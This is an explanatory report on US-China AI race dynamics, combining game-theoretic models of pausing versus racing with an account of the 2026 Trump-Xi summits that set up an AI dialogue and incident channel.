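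Better safety techniques can increase the danger by encouraging states to race. If C is 5 and W is 1, cutting the risk from 15 to 5 per cent turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The danger falls if the states were going to race anyway, but rises from zero to 5 per cent if they would otherwise have paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, the result is more favourable because faster safety research also lets the companies advance sooner without added risk.

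In a stag hunt, each state also needs some confidence that the other will pause. With a 15 per cent risk and W at 1, a state that puts C at 2.5 should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 80 per cent likely to pause. If it puts C at 5, a 38 per cent chance is enough. States that fear the technology more therefore need less trust in each other to reach an agreement.

But both governments have to share that fear. If one puts C at 5 and the other at 1, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first is then better off racing too. Outsiders could easily mistake this for a clash of aims, when the rival may want only security and doubt that AI could escape control. Reassurance about American intentions would not change its behaviour, but evidence about the danger might.

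In Roussel and colleagues' full model, a race is most likely when the two states are nearly level. If one is well ahead, it may choose to pause even though its rival keeps racing, because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe. They call this situation Subversion, since the rival hopes to overtake a more responsible leader. Leavy fears a similar situation, but in the model the leader pauses out of self-interest.

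Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and that this matters more than a few months' lead in research. Parrack reasons that as AI takes over more research, more compute will let a country run more AI researchers, so the United States could slow down without weakening its position much. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute when American companies cannot. If nine American companies split the American total equally, a pooled Chinese project would have as much compute as any one of them.

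Roussel and colleagues admit that the scope for a moratorium looks limited now, but they think it is growing as concern about AI rises. They cite a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and polls in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But their model depends on what the governments believe, which may differ from what the public believes. The figure of 15 per cent is also only a rough estimate based on surveys of researchers, and the table shows how much the model's results depend on it.

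### What the two governments did in late 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. American and Chinese officials discussed AI shortly before the second meeting, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would be in November.

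The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). However, they may not agree about the danger. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control.

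Xi and Trump repeated these positions in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American restrictions on remote access to chips took effect. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua report. But he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

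BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but did not specify what the guardrails would be. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the leaders to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

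The incident channel could help prevent an accident from becoming a crisis, and Amodei has praised it. But it is weak evidence about either government's aims, because a state that intended to race would gain from it as much as one that wanted restraint. Xi's call for coordination is also ambiguous, because a government that feared losing control of AI would make it, and so would one that was behind and hoped its rival would slow down. A concession that gave up some advantage would be stronger evidence. China could admit foreign evaluators to its leading laboratories, for example, or the United States could offer to relax some chip controls in return for limits that both sides could verify.
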